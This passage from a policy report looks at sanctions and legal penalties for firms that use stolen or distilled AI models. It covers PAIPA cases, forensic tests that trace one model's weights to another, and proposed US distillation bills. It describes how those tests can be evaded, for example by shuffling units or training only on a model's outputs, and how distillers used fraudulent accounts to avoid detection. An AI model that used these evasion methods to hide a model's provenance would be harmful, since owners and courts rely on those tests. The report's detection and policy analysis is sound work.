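Some of the delay was unavoidable. PAIPA covers only thefts since January 2023, and investigators needed time to find a case and establish who had benefited. Williams was still stealing in 2025 and didn't plead guilty until that October.

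The law requires the President to sanction anyone the report identifies, but nobody can easily force the President to identify a particular firm. King & Spalding points out that victims have no formal way to submit a case. Even with one, some would hesitate, because a company that accuses a Chinese competitor may lose sales in China.

Long before PAIPA, in December 2014, the U.S. Congress authorised presidents to block the assets of foreigners who knowingly benefit from significant cyber espionage against American companies. The executive order came four months later. Steptoe notes that earlier administrations rarely pursued trade-secret theft under either the order or PAIPA. A lack of legal power is a poor explanation for this, and the obstacle was more likely political. Blocking a large Chinese manufacturer could provoke retaliation and upset trade talks, while sanctioning a Russian broker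 was less risky because the broker was already an outcast.

### The investors in a stolen-technology start-up

The United States used PAIPA a second time on 19 October 2026, in a case closer to ordinary business than the first. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In 2023 Ding founded a start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan, and told potential investors that it could copy and adapt Google's technology.

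The United States sanctioned the start-up and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that Ding had applied to MiraclePlus's start-up programme, citing experience with Google's internal systems, and that MiraclePlus provided seed funding in return for a stake. The State Department treated the investment as significant support for the theft, but didn't accuse MiraclePlus of taking anything from Google.

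This is a much more worrying precedent for a commercial firm than Operation Zero. Investors often back engineers because of what they learned at a previous employer, and it can be difficult to tell whether an engineer is relying on experience or on stolen documents. If Ding did promise to replicate Google's systems, MiraclePlus had some warning. But because the support clause doesn't mention knowledge, the government may not have needed to prove that MiraclePlus should have noticed the theft.

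The sanctions may have done less damage than the precedent suggests. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the same five restrictions that State chose for Operation Zero. Two of the targets are MiraclePlus's yuan funds, which are unlikely to keep much money in the United States. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that OFAC gave the investor's business partners until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings. Jinhua's suppliers had no such period. Shanghai Zhisuan got no extra time, but its founder had been under arrest or on trial since March 2024, so it probably had little business left to lose.

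Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A small start-up and its seed investor were still much less provocative targets than a leading AI developer would have been. Some people in Washington want to sanction the leading developers under PAIPA for distillation.

In both cases, the government waited until an American court had convicted the insider. A jury found Ding guilty of trade-secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood and were enough for sanctions under PAIPA. The sanctions came about three and a half years after the last upload, by which time a stolen AI model would have lost most of its commercial value.

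PAIPA doesn't require a conviction, so officials could move faster. But they would have to establish the theft themselves, and if the thief was a hacker abroad, they might have no defendant to question and no trial evidence to draw on. A firm that bought the model from such a hacker is less likely to be sanctioned under PAIPA unless investigators can connect its copy to the stolen one.

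## Proving that a firm is using a stolen AI model

Investigators who can examine a firm's model weights can usually tell whether they derive from another model. The best recent tests made no mistakes on dozens of public models, though few of the developers had tried to hide their models' origins. Testing is harder when the firm keeps its weights private, and no test can show what its managers knew. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that any firm is using weights stolen from a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

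### What has to be proved

A complete case would show that the firm's model derives from the stolen one, that the firm knew or should have known this, and that it gained as a result, though few penalties require all three.

The government can add a firm to the Entity List without proving that it uses a stolen model, and PAIPA sanctions don't require proof that the firm knew about the theft. Prosecutors do have to prove knowledge, usually with internal messages or a cooperative witness. At the USITC, the victim has to connect the imported product to the stolen secret but doesn't have to show that the importer made a profit. The firm's gain matters most when a court sets damages or a fine.

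Courts and the USITC can also order a firm to hand over its weights and training records. A developer that trained its own model should have months of logs, intermediate copies of the model and large bills for computing power. If the firm can't produce any of these, its opponent may have little need for a statistical test.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Each layer of a model contains thousands of small processing units with their own weights. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them but normally leaves the units in the same order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to detect copying. Its program finds the closest match in one model for each unit in the other. If one model derives from the other, the 17th unit in a layer will generally match the 17th unit in the corresponding layer. If the models are unrelated,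 the matches will be in random order. The program then calculates a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would produce matches at least this orderly.

In a trial on 21 public models, which form 210 pairs, the test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the models was a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 that other developers had trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount Meta had used.

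Shuffling the model's units makes this test fail without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that still works after shuffling, although it can't guarantee an exact p-value.

Cruder attempts to disguise a stolen model tend to ruin it. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) added random noise as large as the weights themselves to part of a small model. The model's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 50 percent to 27 percent, close to guessing, but their test still found an almost perfect match with the original.

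Some other methods are much less accurate. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on up to 770 pairs of models. Two that compare weights missed 6 to 8 percent of related pairs and raised no false alarms. Three that compare the models' internal activity wrongly flagged 71 to 100 percent of unrelated pairs as related, because models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways.

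Tang and colleagues' own method, which tracks how that activity changes from layer to layer, made no errors. But even if the 672 unrelated pairs were a random sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.4 percent. The models came from only seven families, so the uncertainty is larger than that.

Weight comparisons have two other limits that a defendant could exploit. They can show that two models are related, but not necessarily which came first. Zhang and Goldstein admit that their method can't reconstruct a family tree, so an accused firm might argue that both companies built on the same open-weight model. The method also treats two models as related if they started training from the same random weights, even if nobody copied anything afterward. Training records and dates would usually settle either argument.

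### What a 1 percent error rate means

Zhang and Goldstein also compared five methods on a public benchmark, setting each to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs. The weakest caught 37.4 percent of the derived models, an established method called HuRef caught 94.3 percent, and their own caught all.

Suppose an AI company uses HuRef to check 1,000 models from other developers, and 10 of them derive from its stolen model. The test will flag about 9 of those 10 and about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the 19 accusations will be wrong.

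The same test is far more convincing if investigators already suspect a particular firm. If they put the chance that the firm has the stolen model at 50 percent because of payments to a known hacker, a positive result raises that chance to about 99 percent and a negative result lowers it to about 5 percent.

A test with very small p-values can also make mass screening practical. At a false alarm rate of one in 100 million, a company could check all 990 innocent models with almost no risk of accusing any of them. But these rates come mostly from models whose origins were openly stated by their developers. A firm that had bought stolen weights would have more reason to disguise them, and nobody knows how often the tests would miss a skilled disguise.

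The choice of cutoff can matter as much as the method. With a fixed cutoff, Tang and colleagues found that REEF, one of the methods that compare internal activity, wrongly flagged every pair of unrelated models they tested. When Zhang and Goldstein adjusted the cutoff to limit false alarms, REEF identified 63 percent of derived models. An expert who picked the cutoff after seeing the suspect's score could make a weak match look decisive.

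### Testing a model through its answers

An owner that can't get the suspect model's weights has to rely on the model's outputs. Similar answers prove little, because unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, as Zhang and Goldstein note. A model that identifies itself by a rival's name may simply have been trained on web pages that quote the rival. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) concludes that tests based on outputs are generally less reliable than those based on weights.

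Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a more rigorous approach in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Models remember text from late in their training slightly better than earlier text. Developers normally shuffle their training text, so an unrelated model should not favor the same passages. The owner takes passages from its own training data and measures how well the suspect model predicts each one. If the suspect model is better at predicting passages that came later in the owner's training, it probably derives from the owner's model.

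The effect is tiny but becomes clear over enough passages. In tests on 41 models derived from two open families, the p-value was about one in 100 million or smaller for all but six. The three that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so disguising their origin would have left their developers with worse models.

Further training makes the test more expensive. For one model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the researchers needed to query 256 million tokens to get a p-value below one in 10,000. At $3 per million tokens, that would cost less than $800, but the firm might notice so many odd requests and close the account.

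The owner must also have kept a record of the order in which the model was trained on its data. Revealing the full record in court could expose the owner to copyright claims over that data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a harmless part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

If the firm doesn't let outsiders query the model, the owner might still obtain text the model wrote. One version of the test can work with a few hundred tokens of it, but the owner has to retrain copies of its own model on the last part of its training data in a different order. In small-scale experiments, this version stopped working after fairly modest further training.

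### Marks planted by the owner

An owner can prepare for theft by training its model to memorise unusual text. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a method that checks whether a suspect model assigns suspiciously high probability to that text. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which some services don't provide. It still worked after the model was cut down or merged with others, but it had not been tested against deliberate attempts to erase the memorised text.

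A mark can also be accidental. In 2024 the Chinese developers of an open-weight model called MiniCPM suspected that Llama3-V, a project by students in the United States, was a copy. Llama3-V could read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions that the developers had used to train MiniCPM. Two of the students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

A planted mark is unusually persuasive evidence because an ordinary person can understand it. But it is useful only if the owner added it before the theft, and a thief who learns what it is can try to remove it with further training, so the owner would want a court to keep the details confidential.

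### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Both models' weights were public, so outsiders had unusually good evidence.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) suggested that Huawei had made its Pangu model by enlarging Alibaba's Qwen and then continuing to train it. The paper measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer, which gave four curves for each model, with one point per layer. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean identical shapes. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

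Huawei's research lab denied this the next day, saying that the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published code contained an Alibaba copyright notice. The notice is weaker evidence than it sounds, since developers often reuse open-source code to run models they trained themselves. Huawei acknowledged using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

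The accusers made their claim harder to trust. They were hard to identify, and someone deleted their analysis from GitHub, as The Decoder reported. The paper also accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and speculated at length about the company's motives, which the correlations could not establish. A former employee reportedly supported the claim of copying, but this account is also hard to check.

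The method has held up better. On Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, it identified 99.2 percent of derived models with a 1 percent false alarm rate. But HonestAGI compared Pangu with 11 other models, and at that rate the chance of at least one false match would be about 10 percent. The accusation is therefore plausible but well short of proven. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu as a model of unclear origin in 2026.

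A court could have gone further by ordering Huawei to produce its earliest training logs and intermediate copies of the model. But Alibaba had little reason to sue. Its licence allowed companies to modify and sell Qwen2.5-14B, so the worst finding would have been that Huawei failed to give credit and lied about its work. An American company whose secret model had reappeared in China would have much more at stake. But it would probably start with less evidence, because it might not want to publish its own weights for comparison.

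### Evidence of distillation

Comparing weights does not detect copying by a firm that trained its own model on only the answers of another. Zhu and colleagues' tests classify such a "distilled" model as independent because its training started from its own random weights. The best evidence is in the records of the company that supplied the answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using 24,000 accounts to distill its Claude models. The accounts had about 670 exchanges each on average, so many might have looked ordinary in isolation. Anthropic says it identified the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts targeting the same ability.

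| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts, and request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

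The case against MiniMax is probably the strongest. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which would be odd for unconnected customers.

Account records can be misleading when a firm buys access through a reseller, because the payment details may lead to the reseller rather than the firm. One proxy network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, which makes a mistaken identification less likely.

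Anthropic published its conclusions and totals but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its claims. Even the records could show who asked the questions without proving that the answers went into a particular product. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges, and developers also query rival models to test them. But some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is much more useful for training a model than for evaluating one. To prove what happened to the answers, an investigator would need the developer's training data or a witness who had worked with it.

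### Stolen secret or broken contract

Lichtenberg (2026) describes the accusations as part of a debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins." Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that competitors distilled Claude without permission, from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it commercially.

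The best argument for treating this as trade-secret theft is that the secret lies in the model's overall abilities, which no single answer reveals. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up an individual quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many could still be misappropriation of the database behind them. American law also counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, and that seems to cover opening thousands of accounts under false pretences.

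On the other side, AI companies sell answers to millions of people, and their terms typically let customers own what they receive, so the answers are hard to call secret. The law also permits reverse engineering, which is close to learning how a product behaves by using it. *Compulife* is different because the competitor obtained pieces of the database itself, whereas a distiller gets none of the weights. A customer who ignores a ban on training rival models has broken a contract, but if that counted as theft, companies could create crimes by rewriting their terms of service.

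The trade-secret argument seems strongest when a distiller uses false accounts to extract something the company deliberately withholds, such as the model's full reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot, which the White House has also accused of wrongdoing, tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning this way. The argument is much weaker for ordinary answers from an honestly opened account. IAPS, which favours sanctions, concedes that treating distillation as trade-secret theft would be "a novel interpretation".

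If distillation is only a breach of contract, PAIPA doesn't apply. The company could sue for breach, but it might first have to identify the people who opened accounts under false names. Prosecutors could still consider fraud charges over those accounts, and Commerce could use the Entity List.

### Firms that hide, inherit or host a stolen model

A firm that uses stolen weights only internally would be very hard to catch. It might use the model to write software or plan research, and outsiders would have no weights or answers to test. It could also use the model to generate training data for a new one, and comparing the two models' weights would not reveal the connection. This would still count as using the secret, but the proof would probably have to come from an employee, an intelligence agency or a court order. Sanctions might be the most practical penalty because officials can rely on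 classified evidence, if they are willing to act on it.

A firm may build on an open-weight model without knowing that the publisher stole it. Good faith protects the firm only until it receives a credible warning, and a low p-value from a good test of the model's weights would make the warning hard to dismiss. In exceptional circumstances, a federal court can let a firm keep using a trade secret in return for a reasonable royalty, which may be fairer than making an innocent firm rebuild its product.

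The owner would also have to act quickly. If the weights stay on public websites long enough, a court may find that they are no longer secret, and firms that download them after that may owe nothing. The thief would still be liable for the original theft.

Cloud companies usually don't inspect the models that customers run on their servers, so a host may have no reason to know that one is stolen. A specific complaint from the owner would change that. The host could then preserve the weights and usage logs, which might be the best evidence available.

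Hosts could in principle look for stolen models themselves. The fingerprint in Tang and colleagues' method takes up less than 0.3 mebibytes, so an owner could share it without handing over the model. But the host would have to run the customer's model on the owner's secret test questions, and customers with valuable models of their own would probably object.

### Whether anyone has been caught

The public cases involve less capable models or less serious conduct. In 2022 hackers took image-generating models from NovelAI, a small company, and hobbyists were soon using the leaked copies. In January 2024 a language model called Miqu appeared online, and the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. Zhu and colleagues later verified from the weights that Miqu was derived from Llama 2, as Mistral had said. The students behind Llama3-V copied a model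 that was already public.

The lack of a known case involving a frontier model is only weak evidence that no firm has a stolen one. A careful firm would keep stolen weights secret, and a developer that discovered a theft might prefer not to tell its customers and investors.

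## What threats of blacklisting have done to Chinese AI developers

In 2025 and 2026, American officials accused Chinese AI developers of copying American models and threatened to put them on the Entity List or freeze their assets. The accusations mostly concern distillation, not stolen weights, and China rejects them. By late November 2026 the United States had apparently penalised no developer for distillation, and there was little sign that the threats had stopped anyone. One major Chinese release was delayed that autumn, and others may be too, but better defences at American AI companies and new limits on computing power are more likely causes than fear of punishment.

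### From the April memo to the October release

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum on distillation. It accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

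Under the memo, officials would tell American companies what they knew about the distillers' methods, help them coordinate, and develop best practices for defence. On punishment, officials promised only to "explore a range of measures". In a second memo, IAPS complained that the White House had not said which legal powers it would use and had ignored the distillers' access to American chips. President Trump was due in Beijing three weeks later, which may explain some of the caution.

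In June, Reuters reported that the administration was holding back the listings of DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other firms. The interagency committee had approved the listings in 2025, but the administration didn't want to escalate tensions with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Distillation may not have been the reason for DeepSeek's planned listing, since a senior State Department official had accused the company in 2025 of supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

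The news showed Chinese developers that the listings were ready and a penalty could arrive at short notice. But the administration had been unwilling to impose it for months because of relations between the two governments, so a developer that stopped distilling could not expect to be any safer than one that carried on.

Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that on 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. Kratsios said Moonshot had used an internal platform that switched between different ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had used servers with advanced Nvidia chips, some of them in Thailand, but did not explain how the government knew any of this. The Treasury secretary threatened sanctions.

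China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It called the American approach "AI hegemony" and warned that China would take "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests. The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as the leading American ones, and that many American companies distill Chinese models.

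The first argument is fairly weak, because a developer can use distillation late in training. Anthropic had already described MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within a day of the model's launch. The charge of a double standard is stronger. Johnson points out that American AI companies face several lawsuits over training on other people's work without consent or payment. But none of this addresses the claim that Moonshot used covert access to distill Fable.

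Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, three months after the accusation. The threats didn't prevent the release, but outsiders can't see whether they changed how the company trained the model.

Chinese developers showed no sign of a general retreat either. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to run 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over six weeks, nearly twice as many as it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. These accusations don't prove that distillation was increasing, since American companies were also looking harder for it. Still, nobody has reported a fall like the one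 FireEye measured in Chinese hacking.

A search found no actual penalty for distillation. The PAIPA sanctions of October 2026 concerned documents taken from Google. After a seven-month investigation that began in April, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China were still recommending that the government penalize distillers. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student magazine article dated 15 November, was still urging officials to put the accused developers on the Entity List. An unannounced penalty is possible, but it would not deter firms that don't know about it.

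### What listing cost Zhipu

In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer also known as Z.AI, on the Entity List for helping to modernise China's armed forces, not for distillation. Zhipu said at the time that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

Zhipu went on to release some of the most capable open-weight models in the world. In September 2026, when the company had been on the list for 20 months, an American developer found that its newest model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The model did so about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

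The listing probably did limited damage because it added little to the restrictions Zhipu already faced. US rules barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies, listed or not. The listing also did not normally stop Zhipu from renting American chips in a data centre abroad, since nobody had to ship it anything. In January 2026 Zhipu raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong.

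State support may also have helped Chinese developers withstand the threats. According to the House committee, state investment funds and subsidised computing power help leading developers keep operating despite heavy losses. A penalty that costs such a firm some foreign revenue may not force it to change course.

Without the listing, Zhipu might have grown faster or found more foreign partners, and there seems to be no public estimate of any such losses. But Zhipu kept producing new models, whereas Jinhua's listing stopped a factory from opening.

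Zhipu also had little reason to change its behaviour. It was on the list for alleged military ties, so giving up distillation would not have removed the official reason for the listing. Officials also cannot threaten to list a firm that is already listed, so they would have to threaten something worse, such as blocking sanctions.

### Why Chinese AI development slowed

Zhipu had planned to release a model called GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had not done so when Reuters reported the delay on 26 November, according to the version of the report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Reuters also reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power overseas. Its sources spoke anonymously, and Zhipu did not immediately comment.

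One of these people said that American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective and had partly caused Zhipu's delay. This is the best evidence so far for any cause of the delay, and it counts against the idea that threats had deterred Zhipu. If better safeguards delayed the model, Zhipu was presumably still trying to obtain American models' answers, or had at least planned to use them.

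The government may deserve some credit for the safeguards, since the April memo promised to share intelligence with AI companies. But Just Security notes that companies were reluctant to share information with each other because they feared breaking competition law. Sharing intelligence also makes distillation harder without punishing anyone.

The second possible cause is a rule on chips in overseas data centres, which the Commerce Department announced on 16 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on supplying chips to data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The rule also requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Data centres and exporters must check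 whether companies from embargoed countries own or control their customers.

This rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't have caused GLM-5.5's earlier delay. Most of its effects are still to come. Companies with pending or continuing chip sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences. One of Reuters' sources said Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the rule could push the launch into early 2027 or later. Moonshot forecast a 12-month gap on the assumption that it would lose all its overseas computing power, which may not happen.

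The rule is a poor example of a penalty for copying because it restricts Chinese companies' access to chips whether or not they have distilled anything. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and the American companies' clampdown as a joint threat to Chinese developers, but only the clampdown specifically targets distillation.

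Fear of penalties is the explanation with the least evidence. None of the people Reuters cites mentions it. There is also no public evidence that Zhipu or Moonshot closed its accounts with American companies or trained more slowly on its own data, as a developer afraid of sanctions might. To an outsider, either response could look much like a delay caused by safeguards.

Ordinary engineering trouble could also account for part of Zhipu's delay. Zhipu planned to give GLM-5.5 roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model it had been building on, and AI developers often miss their deadlines. Zhipu also kept releasing models. On 23 November it published GLM-5.4, which it said could match models several times larger.

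Safeguards against distillation would not hinder a firm that had stolen a model's weights, but a shortage of computing power would still limit how many customers it could serve and how much further it could train the model.

### Two bills on distillation

Congress has considered turning the threats into law. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in the House on 15 April 2026, according to U.S. Congress records. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, followed on 5 August with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

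Both bills would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign firms had carried out "model extraction attacks". The department would also look for firms that sell fraudulent accounts to people in countries where the model's owner doesn't offer access. It would then publish a list of attackers. The bills cover firms in China and Russia, firms controlled by companies there, and foreigners anywhere who are carrying out an attack.

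They differ mainly in what happens to a firm after Commerce has identified it.

| | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee must vote on whether to list the firm | Commerce must list the firm |
| Attacks that count towards a listing | Those after Commerce's first assessment | Past and present attacks |
| Asset freeze | The President may impose one | The President must impose one |
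| Subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by the firm | Included in the vote | Commerce must list them too |
| How a firm could escape | The committee votes no and the President doesn't act | The President waives the penalties after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

The House column follows the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The senators' announcement, the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), makes their bill sound milder than it is. It states that the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions, but the bill's text says that officials "shall" impose them.

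Even under the BLADE Act, Commerce could avoid a quarrel with Beijing by deciding that the evidence was insufficient, because the act requires it to determine which firms, "if any", have carried out attacks. PAIPA has a similar weakness, but the BLADE Act would make such avoidance more awkward because Commerce would have to report its findings to Congress and update them every year for three years.

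Proof would be easier than in a trade-secret case. Both bills let officials infer a firm's purpose from the volume and timing of its activity, its use of coordinated accounts, or how closely the activity tracks the development of a new model. Much of Anthropic's evidence against MiniMax is of this kind. Officials wouldn't have to find the American model's answers in the firm's training data.

Neither bill would penalize a firm that only benefits from someone else's distillation. A company that built a product on Kimi K3, for example, would not have attacked anyone, even if it knew how Moonshot had trained the model.

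The Senate's BLADE Act is better suited to stolen weights than the House bill, whose definition of an attack refers to "querying". The BLADE Act refers to "extraction" that gets around access controls, which might cover a spy who copied the weights from a server. But the purpose of the extraction must be to make or improve another AI model, and a firm that only ran the stolen copy could argue that it had not done either.

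Neither bill appears to have become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its bill 43 to 0 in April. In June, Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to what appears to be the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence bill. It is unclear whether either version includes the measures on distillation. The U.S. Senate sent the BLADE Act to its banking committee on the day the senators introduced it.

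### The case for penalties

Supporters argue that the accused developers gain a lot from distillation and currently face almost no penalty for it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that distillation helps China get around chip controls, because a developer can copy abilities that would take more computing power to develop itself. American companies can close accounts, but they can't leave a foreign firm worse off than if it had never tried distillation.

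Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List and moving to sanctions only if the campaigns continue. It argues that the President should decide when to act, because a threat is useful in bargaining only if the President can withdraw it when the other side gives way. On this view, a law requiring the President to impose sanctions would remove that leverage.

The events of 2025 and 2026 weaken that reasoning, though it is sound in principle. The administration already had this freedom and used it to hold back listings that its own committee had approved. A firm that sees officials hesitate for a year may conclude that the next threat is empty too. The BLADE Act would make inaction harder by requiring the President to give Congress written reasons for sparing a firm.

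But the BLADE Act would give a firm that has already distilled American models little reason to stop. Its past attacks would require a listing and an asset freeze, which it could escape only through a waiver. The House bill handles this better because the committee's vote on listing covers only attacks after the first assessment, so a developer could avoid that vote by stopping in time. The President could still freeze its assets over earlier attacks.

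The House bill requires the committee to vote within 210 days of enactment. That deadline could fall only 30 days after Commerce finishes its first assessment, leaving little time to detect new attacks. The bill sets no deadline for later votes.

The assessments could be valuable even if no penalties followed. Just Security concedes that the public evidence doesn't show how much any Chinese developer depends on distillation. A modest penalty might be enough for a developer that could easily give it up, but one whose business depends on it might continue despite a severe penalty.

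IAPS wants to go further than either bill. It proposes that Congress treat every firm identified under the House bill as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft, which would allow sanctions under PAIPA without waiting for courts to decide whether distillation is theft. It also suggests barring federal agencies from using the firms' models. That ban would be comparatively simple to enforce, but it would do little harm to a Chinese developer with few American government customers.

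### Researchers, open-weight users and retaliation

The most serious drafting problem is that, under both bills, training a model on a closed model's answers can count as an attack merely because the owner's terms of service forbid it. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that these terms are private contracts, differ between companies, change often, and may forbid harmless conduct. Maldonado would instead require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to copy the model's abilities.

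The problem Maldonado described in the House bill is worse in the BLADE Act, which sets no minimum size for an attack despite the words "large-scale" in its title. A university group in France that trained a small research model on a few thousand answers, against the owner's terms, would seem to qualify. If Commerce identified the group, the law would require the government to list it and freeze its assets unless the President granted a waiver. Officials would probably overlook such a case, but researchers would have to rely on those officials' good sense. Maldonado's proposal to exempt academic research, open-source development and security testing would protect researchers better.

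Another concern is the quality of the evidence, since Commerce would probably depend heavily on what American AI companies told it about their foreign competitors. It also could not publish the American companies' confidential information without permission. Maldonado proposes a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, which would give a wrongly accused firm something to contest and other firms a clearer idea of what to avoid.

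Penalties could also hurt Americans who use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that these models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Blocking sanctions would disrupt these users more than adding the developers to the Entity List would. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which an American company could not do with a blocked firm. The status of free downloads under sanctions law is unsettled. According to China's commerce ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models.

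Just Security acknowledges these costs and recommends exemptions and time for companies to wind down their dealings. These would reduce the disruption but also give a sanctioned developer more time to find other customers and hosts.

China has not said what its countermeasures would be. Its 2023 ban on Micron shows that it can target an American company whose products Chinese buyers can replace. It may also be able to restrict overseas access to its most advanced AI models, which would hurt the American companies that rely on them. The House committee cites reports that Beijing has considered doing so. China is most likely to retaliate against the penalties that would hurt its developers most, and the risk of retaliation has already delayed the blacklisting of DeepSeek.

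## Working out whether a threatened penalty would deter a firm

The threat of a penalty should deter a firm from using a stolen AI model if the firm expects to lose more than it would gain, that is, if p × L > G. Here p is the chance of the penalty, L is the firm's loss if it is penalised, net of any help from its government, and G is its gain from the model.

p is the product of three chances: that somebody detects the use, that investigators can then prove it, and that officials or a court then impose the penalty. If officials never act on the evidence, p is zero and the threat deters nobody, however strong the evidence is. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, Nagin likewise describes the certainty of punishment as a series of conditional probabilities.

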